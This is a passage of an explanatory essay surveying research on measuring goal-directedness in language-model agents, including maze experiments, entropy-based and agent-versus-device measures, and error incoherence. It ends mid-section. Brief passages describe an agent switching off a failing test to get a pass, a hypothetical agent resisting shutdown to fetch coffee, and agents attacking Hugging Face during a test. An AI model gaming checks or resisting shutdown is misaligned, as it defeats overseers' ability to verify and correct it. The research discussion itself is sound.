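# Do AI agents pursue coordinated goals? Evidence from their observed behaviour

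## What would it mean for an AI agent to pursue a goal?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it stops or is stopped. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and do research, often running many at once for hours or days. Some people who study agents think that one that works its way past a series of obstacles is pursuing a goal, and that many doing so side by side may be pursuing one together. Others think each agent tries whatever looks promising at the moment, and that its path looks purposeful only in hindsight. Both views are somewhat plausible in cases like that of July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

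The disagreement affects how to stop an agent. An agent with a steady goal will look for another route when someone blocks the first, so blocking one does little. If an agent merely takes openings as they come, closing the opening may be enough, though it is harder to predict which one the agent will take next.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the text that comes next. It can't act on its own. Developers make it into an agent by adding an ordinary program that finds a command in the model's output, carries it out on a computer, and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes the next piece. Each turn of this loop consists of reasoning that the model writes out in words (its chain of thought), an action such as opening a file, and the result.

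*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied almost the simplest possible agent of this kind. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a maze drawn in text characters. At each step the model saw the whole maze, reasoned, and named one of four moves. The run ended when the agent reached the goal square or had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route.

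That step limit is a budget, the amount of computation or text an agent may use before its run ends. Agents that repair software have larger budgets, but a run that stops with the work half done may still show only that the budget was small. Memory is also limited. The weights normally stay fixed while an agent works, so anything it learns about its task has to be in its input text, which has a maximum length. On a long task, the surrounding program drops or summarises the older parts. An instruction from the first hour can disappear this way unless the agent has saved it in a file. Arghal and colleagues chose a fully visible maze partly to remove the need for memory, since an agent that forgets where it has been can look like an agent with no goal.

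"The model did it" can refer to the model, an instance or a run. The model is the set of weights. An instance is one running copy of the model, and a company can start thousands at once, each with its own task and memory. One instance can't see what another reads unless they have a channel between them, such as a shared folder. A run is one instance's work on one task, from launch to stop, and its transcript records the agent's reasoning, its actions and the results it saw. Models usually choose their words partly by chance, so two runs that start from the same text can diverge. Arghal and colleagues therefore sent the agent through every maze ten times and estimated the model's tendencies from how often it chose each move.

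### Two agents and a failing program

Goal-directedness is the degree to which an agent's behaviour can be explained and predicted by assuming it serves a particular goal. In loosely directed search, an agent tries whatever looks promising at each step, without a plan that fixes the order of the steps or where they end. Each step may be sensible, but it isn't linked to a distant goal.

Suppose a shop's invoicing program fails a test, and a programmer asks two agents to fix it. Both run the tests, read the error message, open the file it names and find the faulty function. They print some intermediate values, see that the tax is wrong, change a line and run the tests again. A second error appears, and both trace it to a library, a package of code that somebody else maintains. After ten steps the two transcripts match almost line for line. This is unsurprising, because when the error messages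 are clear, the step that looks most promising is also the one that leads to the goal.

At the eleventh step, the computer denies permission to change the library. The first agent looks for another way to get correct invoices. It corrects the figure after the library returns it, switches to a different library, or tells the programmer what is blocking it. The second agent responds to the newest message, "permission denied". It inspects the permission settings, notices an outdated configuration file, updates it, sees an unrelated warning, and twenty steps later is tidying code that has nothing to do with invoices. Or it finds a setting that disables the failing test, uses it, and stops because no error remains.

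That last ending is hard to interpret, because an agent whose goal was to make the test pass, regardless of the invoices, would also switch the test off, and would do so systematically. One transcript may not be enough to tell such an agent from one that is searching loosely. Running the task again with the setting locked would help. An agent directed at a pass should then find another way to get one, such as writing the expected answer into the program, while a loose searcher would be about as likely to end up somewhere else. Ten smooth steps provide very little evidence of a goal, because they don't show what stays the same when the obstacles change.

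Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two tic-tac-toe programs. One uses the rules to search for the best move, and the other looks up each move in a table. They play identically until the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the lookup program now loses to any reasonably sensible opponent. Only the searching program seems to have been trying to win, and the earlier games could not have revealed this difference.

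Real agents seem to fall between the two descriptions, even in a maze. When Arghal and colleagues put a locked door in the way and a key elsewhere, their agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. In another maze, where a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, it collected the key in about two thirds of runs. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Assuming that the agent is heading for the goal square predicts about 97% of its moves in the maze without the door. Many of the other moves look like attempts to get whatever seems useful.

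### The intentional stance, and whether to look inside

This way of treating goals follows what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view as saying that we are justified in ascribing mental states such as goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour. For example, people could in principle predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits, but in practice they assume it will make a good move and look for the good moves. On Dennett's account, there is no further question of whether the computer *really* wants to win. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns this idea into a formal measure of how much better than chance a given goal predicts a system's choices.

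The stance works less well for language models than for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a triad of beliefs, desires and actions, in which an observer who knows two can work out the third. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so where it goes reveals where it believes the food is. With a language model, we are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit the same action. The agent that switched off the invoice test may have wanted a pass by any means, or it may equally have wanted correct invoices and mistakenly believed the test was out of date. We can at least check such guesses against an agent's series of actions, which a model that only answers questions does not provide.

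Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might want the cheese now or to keep for later. Several of these interpretations can predict its behaviour equally well, and if prediction is the only justification for attributing a goal, there is no basis for choosing between them. On their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well an observer's model fits the system.

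One can accept most of this argument and still find its conclusion less damaging than it sounds. An experimenter could answer many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse by swapping the cheese or changing the maze. The possible refinements are endless, but someone who wants to know whether an agent will work around a locked file does not need to exhaust them. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using such measures as practical tools, provided that users keep the assumptions in mind.

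A rival tradition in philosophy holds that a reason for acting is a cause inside the agent, which would make goal-directedness a matter of inner structure. The argument for judging by behaviour is that whether an agent is safe and does its job depends on what it does, so two systems that would act alike in every possible situation should get the same verdict. The argument for looking inside is that nobody ever observes every possible situation. For example, the Go program AlphaGo chose its moves by searching through possible continuations, but the network it used to judge positions could play strong Go with no search at all. Someone reading the record of a game might not be able to tell which of the two had played, but knowing would help them predict play in an unfamiliar position. The two camps are closer than they appear, because both want to know what an agent would do in unobserved situations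 and they disagree about what evidence to trust there.

Arghal and colleagues trained a small second network, a probe, to read from the model's internal activity what stood on each square of the maze. The decoded map was rough, with around 70% of squares right. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal. The evidence is only suggestive, because with just four moves to choose from, some of the agreement must be luck. The agent also may not have been using the map that the probe decoded, since its moves did not change when the researchers altered the internal activity at a single layer, at the points where the probe had read it.

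They also looked for plans, with a result that bears directly on loosely directed search. From the activity just before the model began to reason, their best decoder predicted the agent's next move correctly 41.5% of the time, and just after the reasoning 66.5%. It got the next five moves all correct in only 7.3% of cases, and there the activity from *before* the reasoning served better. Guessing would manage five in a row about once in a thousand tries, so something plan-like is present. It is faint, though, and would fit an agent that has a rough idea of where it is heading and works out each move when it gets there. (A decoder's failure to find a longer plan does not prove that there is none.)

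Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this kind of search can succeed in general, since different systems may realise the same goal in entirely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a classifier to try to identify from the weights alone which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. The test was hard, because raw weights are about the least readable form a goal could take. Arghal and colleagues avoided this difficulty by reading the activity of one model while it worked, but their findings hold only for that model.

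### Why "it maximises something" is not enough

If goals are whatever predicts behaviour, mathematics might settle whether an AI agent has them. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by its probability. Theorists have long used what are known as coherence arguments to claim that any agent that departs from this pattern loses by it. For example, someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap, ends up after three swaps with the original fruit and three pennies fewer. Some writers on AI risk inferred that a sufficiently capable AI would look like a utility maximiser and would therefore have goals.

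In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah showed that the last step fails. Take any system at all, and call its policy the complete list of what it would do after every possible history *h* of events. Now define a utility function over histories and actions:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour scores higher, so it maximises *U* perfectly whatever it does. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A, and an agent that follows a table of actions filled in at random. Each of them maximises a utility function, nobody can exploit any of them, and none has a goal in the ordinary sense. The agent that wandered off from the invoices also maximised a utility function,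 one that rewards taking exactly the steps it took.

One objection is that such systems are not intelligent, and that only intelligent ones matter. Shah answered that a twitching robot could contain a part that predicts the future very well but doesn't affect the twitching. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but that follows from what people want to build, not from the theorems.

Critics mostly accept the logic but dispute its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts the argument as technically sound but finds that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) defends the claim in her title, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Another common reply is that developers reward agents for results, and that this training will eliminate twitching and running in circles. This seems right,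 and it is a good reason to expect today's agents to be somewhat directed towards outcomes. We still need observation to establish which outcomes an agent pursues and how firmly it holds to them.

A useful definition has to rule out Shah's *U*, and requiring goals to be simple is the obvious way to start, though it isn't enough. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask whether a policy is close to the best possible for many "sparse" reward functions, meaning ones that give a reward in only a few situations, such as on reaching a particular square. This excludes a function that gives a separate reward for each step of a wandering path. But "choose actions that begin with A" is also a very simple rule, and Shah, who wanted to exclude it, admitted that he had no theory of how to. Requiring the goal to concern outcomes in the world, not the actions themselves,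 helps. Grace does this by defining goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

The definition also requires the agent to adapt to changed circumstances, which is how the two tic-tac-toe programs differed. Arghal and colleagues tested a mild form of this by mirroring and rotating their mazes and swapping start and goal, and found no significant change in how well the agent did. The goal must also predict new cases, because a goal that an observer infers from past behaviour and revises after every surprise explains nothing. Countless functions like *U* fit the first ten steps of a repair but predict different eleventh steps. An observer who says "It is trying to get the invoices right" is predicting what the agent will do about the locked library, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. Shah's example of such a prediction is the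 worry that an agent sent to fetch coffee will resist being switched off, since it could not then fetch the coffee.

### One run, one model, one group

"Do AI agents pursue goals?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The first question is whether, within a single run, an agent at step 300 still serves the end it served at step 3, after setbacks and after its early instructions may have dropped out of memory. One long transcript can provide some evidence about this, but it reveals little about the model, because another run of the same model on the same task might have gone differently.

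Whether a model has a goal depends on how it behaves across many runs. If a hundred instances all meet the locked library and nearly all find their way to correct invoices, the tendency probably lies in the model or in the instructions they all received. Every run can be goal-directed without the model having a single goal, if some instances steadily pursue correct invoices and others a passing test. Or each run might stray a good deal, even though the runs tend towards one outcome on average.

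A group of agents acts as one only if its members coordinate, meaning that they adjust their actions to one another so that the group achieves what separate efforts would not. A shared goal does not guarantee coordination. Twenty instances trying to repair the same program can still overwrite one another's corrections. Similar behaviour does not prove coordination either, though it is easy to mistake for it in AI agents, because instances of one model with the same instructions are near copies and will often do the same thing at the same moment without any contact.

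An agent's goal is also harder to infer when it interacts with other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice in a maze with one piece of cheese, each able to see which way the other turns. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead its rival. Both the other mouse and the experimenter have to guess which.

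## How can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

MacDermott and colleagues also use the example of a mouse looking for cheese to explain their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Other researchers have weighed goal-seeking against mechanical explanations of the same moves, measured how much of its skill a model applies to a task, or compared an agent's moves with the best possible ones. All these methods work on small problems. They differ in how much the experimenter has to know beforehand, which largely determines whether they are useful for agents that do real work.

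### Scoring a mouse

A mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can see where the cheese is, then moves left or right. To measure how goal-directed the mouse is, an experimenter needs its policy (how often it goes each way in each situation) or a set of recorded runs from which to estimate it. The experimenter also needs a candidate goal, written as a utility function (+1 for getting the cheese, −1 for missing it), and a way to work out the outcome of each move.

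The next step is to predict what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. It would be too strict to assume that it always succeeds, since a clumsy mouse may want cheese as well. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that the mouse could have. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, and maximising it avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its level of success.) They then find the policy in this family that best predicts the real mouse, and compare its predictions with blind guessing:

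MEG = max over *m* of the average of Σ [ log₂ *m*(*a* | *s*) − log₂(1/*k*) ]

Here *m* is a policy from the family, *m*(*a* | *s*) is the probability it gives to the choice *a* that the mouse made in situation *s*, and *k* is the number of options. We sum over the choices within each run, then average over all runs. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

Random guessing gives each of the two directions a probability of ½, whose base-2 logarithm is −1. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best predictor gives every choice a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor gives 0.8 to the cheese and 0.2 to the other side. The average logarithm is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72, so the score is −0.72 − (−1) = 0.28 bits. If it goes to the cheese half the time, knowing the goal doesn't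 help predict its choices, and the score is 0.

The large drop from 1 to 0.28 for a mouse that usually succeeds makes more sense if we think of bits as evidence. After ten runs, the perfect mouse has provided 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of cheese-seeking over chance. The 80% mouse has provided 2.8 bits on average, or about 7 to 1.

In this example, a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as one that reliably seeks it. Every policy in the family gives each option a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power β × utility, where β is the strength of the goal's influence on the choice. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, at β ≈ 0.69 it takes the cheese 80% of the time, and as β grows that probability approaches 100%. β can also be negative, which describes a mouse that runs away from cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend the avoider's score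 by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance, which would give the avoider −1. The unsigned version has some merit for AI agents, since an agent that fails every question of a test it could easily pass is also behaving systematically.

MEG doesn't change when the utility function is multiplied by a constant. A simpler method that fixed β at 1 would give the perfect mouse a higher score for a utility function of +2 for cheese and −2 for none than for one of +1 and −1, although both describe the same preference. MEG is also zero for any outcome that the system can't affect. Its maximum is higher for longer tasks. A route of twenty moves with four options at each allows up to 40 bits, so a higher score on a longer task need not mean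 a more goal-directed agent.

### When the goal is unknown

If the experimenter has no particular goal in mind, MacDermott and colleagues compute MEG for a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. Someone who suspects only that the cheese matters to the mouse has three cases to consider: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers not getting it, or doesn't care. For larger problems, the researchers represent the utility function with a small neural network and adjust it, together with β, until the predictions stop improving. This search may not find the best solution, so the result is a lower bound.

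One experiment scored how strongly a program's behaviour was directed towards its real goal, and towards an unknown goal. The program had to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares from one top corner to the other without stepping off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. As its moves became more random, both scores fell towards zero. Enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four made the task easier and lowered the score for the real goal. Many policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that a program is pursuing the goal. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the program always went to the nearest goal squares, which made it look strongly directed towards those squares alone. Someone who didn't know the reward would have inferred a narrower goal than the one the program was optimising.

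MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it will score at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. An observer interested in the agent's goal for next week can therefore look for evidence of it tomorrow. But the observer can't tell from a high score whether the agent wants an outcome for its own sake or needs it to reach another.

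The class of goals also has to exclude utility functions over the agent's own actions. Otherwise every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, which is the triviality problem again. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The experimenter has to choose an outcome in the world instead, and a poor choice can make the score misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also score very differently if their first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. Finally, computing MEG requires running various policies in the environment, so a log of what an agent did isn't enough.

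### Agent or device?

MEG compares goal-seeking with chance, but loosely directed search isn't random, because a system that only reacts to whatever is in front of it can still behave very regularly. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats this kind of reaction as the rival explanation to goal-seeking. It defines a device as a system best described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent as one best described by what it is trying to achieve.

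Their method takes a record of what a system saw and did, a set of possible devices and a set of possible goals. It computes how probable the actions would be if the system were a device, averaging over all the devices in the set, and how probable they would be if it were an agent, averaging over all the goals. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | actions) = *P*(actions | agent) / [ *P*(actions | agent) + *P*(actions | device) ]

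The experimenters moved a triangle by hand through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanation assumed that the triangle's goal was one of the balloons and that it usually took a shortest route there, with some unknown rate of error. The device explanation assumed that the triangle's next move depended only on its last move and what was directly in front of it. With 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, there are more than 100 trillion possible rule tables. Averaging over so many tables puts the device explanation at a disadvantage when little behaviour has been observed, because it spreads probability over many possible behaviours.

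The results below are in bits of surprise, where lower is better and each bit of difference doubles the odds.

| What the triangle did | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps (36 would do) | 121 | 104 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
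| Set off for one balloon, then went to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

One short rule about turning predicts the wall-follower's path far better than any of the four goals, although a person watching it might think that it wants to avoid walls. The slow trip to the blue balloon counts as goal-directed despite thirty wasted steps, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there.

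The figure of 44 for the triangle that changed goals depends on an extra assumption. Orseau and colleagues let an agent switch goals during a run, with a probability that shrinks as the run goes on. Without this assumption, the agent explanation takes 133 bits, more than the device explanation. The same path can therefore be strong evidence for or against a goal, depending on whether the observer thinks that agents may change their goals. This choice matters for studies of long runs, because if the assumed probability of switching is high enough, a series of unconnected reactions can look like a series of short-lived goals.

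The random walk shows a different weakness. The method assigns a 92% probability to the device explanation, although the triangle was following neither a rule nor a goal. Blind guessing among four moves would have produced exactly 200 bits of surprise over 100 steps, and both explanations did worse. The percentage only compares the two explanations, so it can be high even when both predict badly. An investigator should always report the surprise alongside the percentage.

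The method can only recognise goals on its list. It would have had to classify a triangle heading for something other than a balloon as a clumsy balloon-seeker or a device. In theory, one can replace the lists of goals and device rules with every goal and rule that a computer program could express, giving shorter programs more weight. Nobody can compute this version exactly. It also blurs the distinction between agents and devices, because a device's program can contain a general-purpose planner, which makes any agent equivalent to a device with a program longer by a fixed amount. Giving less weight to programs that take longer to run reduces the blurring. However, this counts all of a device's computing time but none of an agent's planning time, so Orseau and colleagues have to penalise goals to stop everything from looking like an agent.

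The verdict also doesn't reveal how a system works inside. Orseau and colleagues point out that even AlphaGo's network playing without search is easier to describe in terms of goals, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. Similarly, a language model's loosely directed search may be reactive in the relevant sense, but no table of 24 situations comes close to describing it. The device explanation might therefore be rejected only because nobody had written a good one.

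### How much of its skill does a model use?

An agent may also fail because it isn't able to do better. A low score from either method could then mean a weak goal or a weak agent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by first measuring what a model can do. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

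GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

*R* is the model's average result on a task, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the best average result that a model with the same skills could get. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and that random pairs average 15 cm. If the model could average 17 cm by making full use of its measuring skill, but its towers average 16.5 cm, then GD = (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does its best. A score above 1 would show that the experimenters had underestimated the model's skills.

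Nobody can observe *R*\*, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting the task into parts and testing the model on each part alone. In the tower task, the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is off by around 10%, and the instructions explain that repeated readings help. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is their estimate of *R*\*.

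They used four tasks with three, four or five blocks:

- Information Gathering is the two-block tower just described.
- In Cognitive Effort, the model knows all the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The separate tests measure how many arrangements it can think of, how accurately it evaluates them and whether it picks the best.
- In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the towers move by move. There is a 20% chance at each move that the environment substitutes a random action, and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia appears as a distraction.
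- The combined task withholds the heights as well, so that the model has to measure, plan and build.

The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. None appeared fully goal-directed on Information Gathering or the combined task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall may be noise. The models usually fell short by measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The length of the text the model had to handle did not explain this decline. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

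Goal-directedness was also distinct from success. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built about as well within the larger task as when they only had to build. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built nearly perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others on the whole task.

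There is decent evidence that goal-directedness is a stable, general trait of a model. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. That order also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, though the Gemini models were exceptions. Encouragement had a limited effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouraged model still fell well short of what its skills allowed. Eight models and one toy world are a small base of evidence, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

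The method also assumes that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. If a model also performs below its ability in the separate tests, *R*\* is too low and the final score too high. The model must also understand how the parts fit together, or a planning failure will look like a lack of effort. The transcripts suggest that the models nearly always did, although on three of the tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also excluded runs that didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about a hundred. This was rare for the larger models, but the missing runs may have included some of the least goal-directed behaviour.

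These models may also score low because their developers trained them to keep answers short and finish promptly, which leads them to take too few measurements. They might then be pursuing a different goal quite steadily, but the score measures only how fully they pursue the goal in their instructions.

Unfortunately, no one seems to have published a repeat of these tests on newer models. The experiment left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting. Everitt and colleagues tried some in early 2025, but the models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The agents that companies now leave to work for hours are mostly reasoning models, so it is unclear whether the finding that models under-use their skills applies to them.

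### Comparing an agent with the best possible moves

In a maze, an experimenter can calculate the best move from every square exactly. Arghal and colleagues did this for an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B. They generated 300 mazes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to dense with walls, and ran the agent 3,000 times in total. For each run, they computed the share of moves that lay on a shortest route to the goal.

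That share fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest. It fell more as the walls got denser, from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the densest. The agent's choices also varied more between runs as the mazes got harder. The lower shares could mean that the goal has less influence on the agent after a few turns, or that the agent still pursues it but can't work out the way. We can't tell which from the moves alone, without separate tests of skill like those of Everitt and colleagues.

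The maps decoded from the model's activity explain only some of the agent's wrong moves. In mazes with few walls, 88.4% of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map, but in the densest mazes, where the agent had the most trouble, only 37.4% were. If the decoded map were the agent's picture of the maze, its moves should also fit the map better than the maze itself. Averaged over the different maze sizes, however, 82.5% of moves were right on the map and about 87% were right in the maze, so the agent evidently had information that the decoding missed.

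Arghal and colleagues reply that the single most likely position for the agent and the goal is too crude a summary of a blurred map. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real maze did. The point is fair, but some of the improvement must be automatic, because each extra candidate position gives a move another chance to count as right.

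Changing the model's internal activity at a single layer had no effect on the agent's moves in 456 attempts. Replacing the activity at all layers at once with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else always changed the moves. The information seems to be spread through the network, but replacing everything the model has computed about a maze is similar to showing it another maze.

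In an early version of the task, fog hid any square that the agent hadn't yet come near, so it had to explore and remember. Real work is usually more like this foggy maze than the open one, but the attempt at realism failed. GPT-OSS-20B doubled back needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends that it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. Both models reasoned almost entirely about the next step from the current square. This looks a lot like loosely directed search, but Arghal and colleagues suspect that the models had never trained on such problems.

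### Inferring what the agent values

A follow-up study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), dropped the assumption that the agent values what the instructions tell it to value. The researchers put the same model in a maze with a key and a locked door, recorded 3,194 decisions, and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer from those decisions the value the agent seemed to place on each situation. They then combined these values with beliefs decoded from the model's internal activity. The belief-action gap is the value the agent gives up by making its actual move instead of the best move according to its apparent beliefs and values.

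The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards. Reasoning therefore seems to bring the agent's moves more closely into line with its values, even though the decoded belief about the agent's location became vaguer. However, the inferred values were poor predictors. In cases held back from the fitting, they predicted the right move 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. If the inferred values are wrong, the gap does not show how far the agent's moves depart from its actual values.

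The better-supported findings are about when the agent settles on a move. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. Its choice changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the text contained an explicit decision, the forced choice had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. A score based on moves alone would not distinguish these cases from misreading the maze.

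### Agents that work for days

When an agent spends three days writing software, nobody knows the best action at each step, and nobody can list all the goals the agent might have. Its actions also change its environment, so an experimenter can't run thousands of alternatives from the same starting point.

This rules out comparing an agent's moves with the best possible ones, except in small tests built for the purpose. MEG doesn't need a list of goals, since it can search through a flexible class of them, but it does need those repeated runs. MacDermott and colleagues have tried it only on small grids, and they expect that the calculation may be intractable for large problems. Someone must also decide which outcomes to measure, and in open-ended work they may not think of the one that matters.

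The agent-or-device comparison might apply more widely than the experiments suggest. Its formula needs only a probability for the next action under each explanation, and these probabilities need not come from a solved maze. One could give another language model the transcript so far and a hypothesis about the agent's goal, and have it predict the next action. One hypothesis would have to be that the agent is searching with only loose direction, and this would have to be described as fairly as the others. The results would depend on how accurately the model predicts, and the method could not identify a goal that was missing from the list of hypotheses. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can easily resolve the ambiguities in such a list, and think that any workable measure would have to draw on simulations of social practices.

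The skill-adjusted measure is probably the easiest to extend, because it uses the goal in the instructions and needs only parts of the job that can also be given to a model as separate tasks. A company could compare how thoroughly an agent tests its code when testing is the whole assignment and when it is thirty hours into a larger project. The company would have to check again that the length of the text did not cause the difference, since an agent's input after thirty hours is much longer than a conversation about five blocks. It also could not tell from a low score whether the agent was making little effort or putting its effort into something else, which is what people most want to know when an agent does something that nobody asked for.

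Reading a model's internal activity could help measure goal-directedness, for those who have access to the weights. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) did this without knowing any best policy. They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. Before the model began to write each job, they found signs of it in 122 attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier text. Given the activity of these heads from three tokens before the code began, the same model could describe the coming job correctly about 90% of the time, as judged by another language model that gave credit for partial matches. When the researchers transplanted the activity from that point into a half-written program in another programming language, the model wrote code for the transplanted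 job 96% of the time. Some of the network's activity therefore specifies what to do separately from how to do it, and affects what the model writes.

This is stronger evidence of a goal than the decoded mazes, though the goals were the next items on a list in the model's instructions. An agent that works for days will run into many obstacles, and Sen Sharma and colleagues also note that models of this size do not reliably persist when they run into one.

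For long, open runs, an investigator can do a rougher version of these comparisons by hand. After reading only the early part of a transcript, the investigator writes down a few candidate goals and a description of loose search. Before reading on, they record what the agent would do at the next few obstacles under each one. A single transcript will give small counts, so it is better to use several runs.

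## When models fail, do they pursue a wrong goal or err at random?

Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails the same way each time. If it does, the failures have a consistent cause, possibly a goal that nobody meant it to have. A single wrong goal is a less likely explanation for failures that vary from run to run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this consistency and found that language models' errors become less consistent the longer the models reason and act. They expect advanced AI to cause occasional industrial accidents, and think it is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their blog post about the work gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

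The trend with length is probably real for the models tested. The prediction has much weaker support, because only one of the tests used agents and none gave a model a wrong goal to pursue. Behaviour that follows a steady goal can also look random on the measure used.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has a bias. One that gives the same person a different reading every time has variance. Statisticians split error in the same way:

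Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually apply this to a model that they train several times over. Hägele and colleagues instead take one finished model and give it the same task again and again. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

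Incoherence = Variance / Error

Incoherence over a set of questions is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if its errors cancel out on average. Because it measures the share of error that comes from variance rather than the total error, a more accurate model can be more incoherent than a less accurate one.

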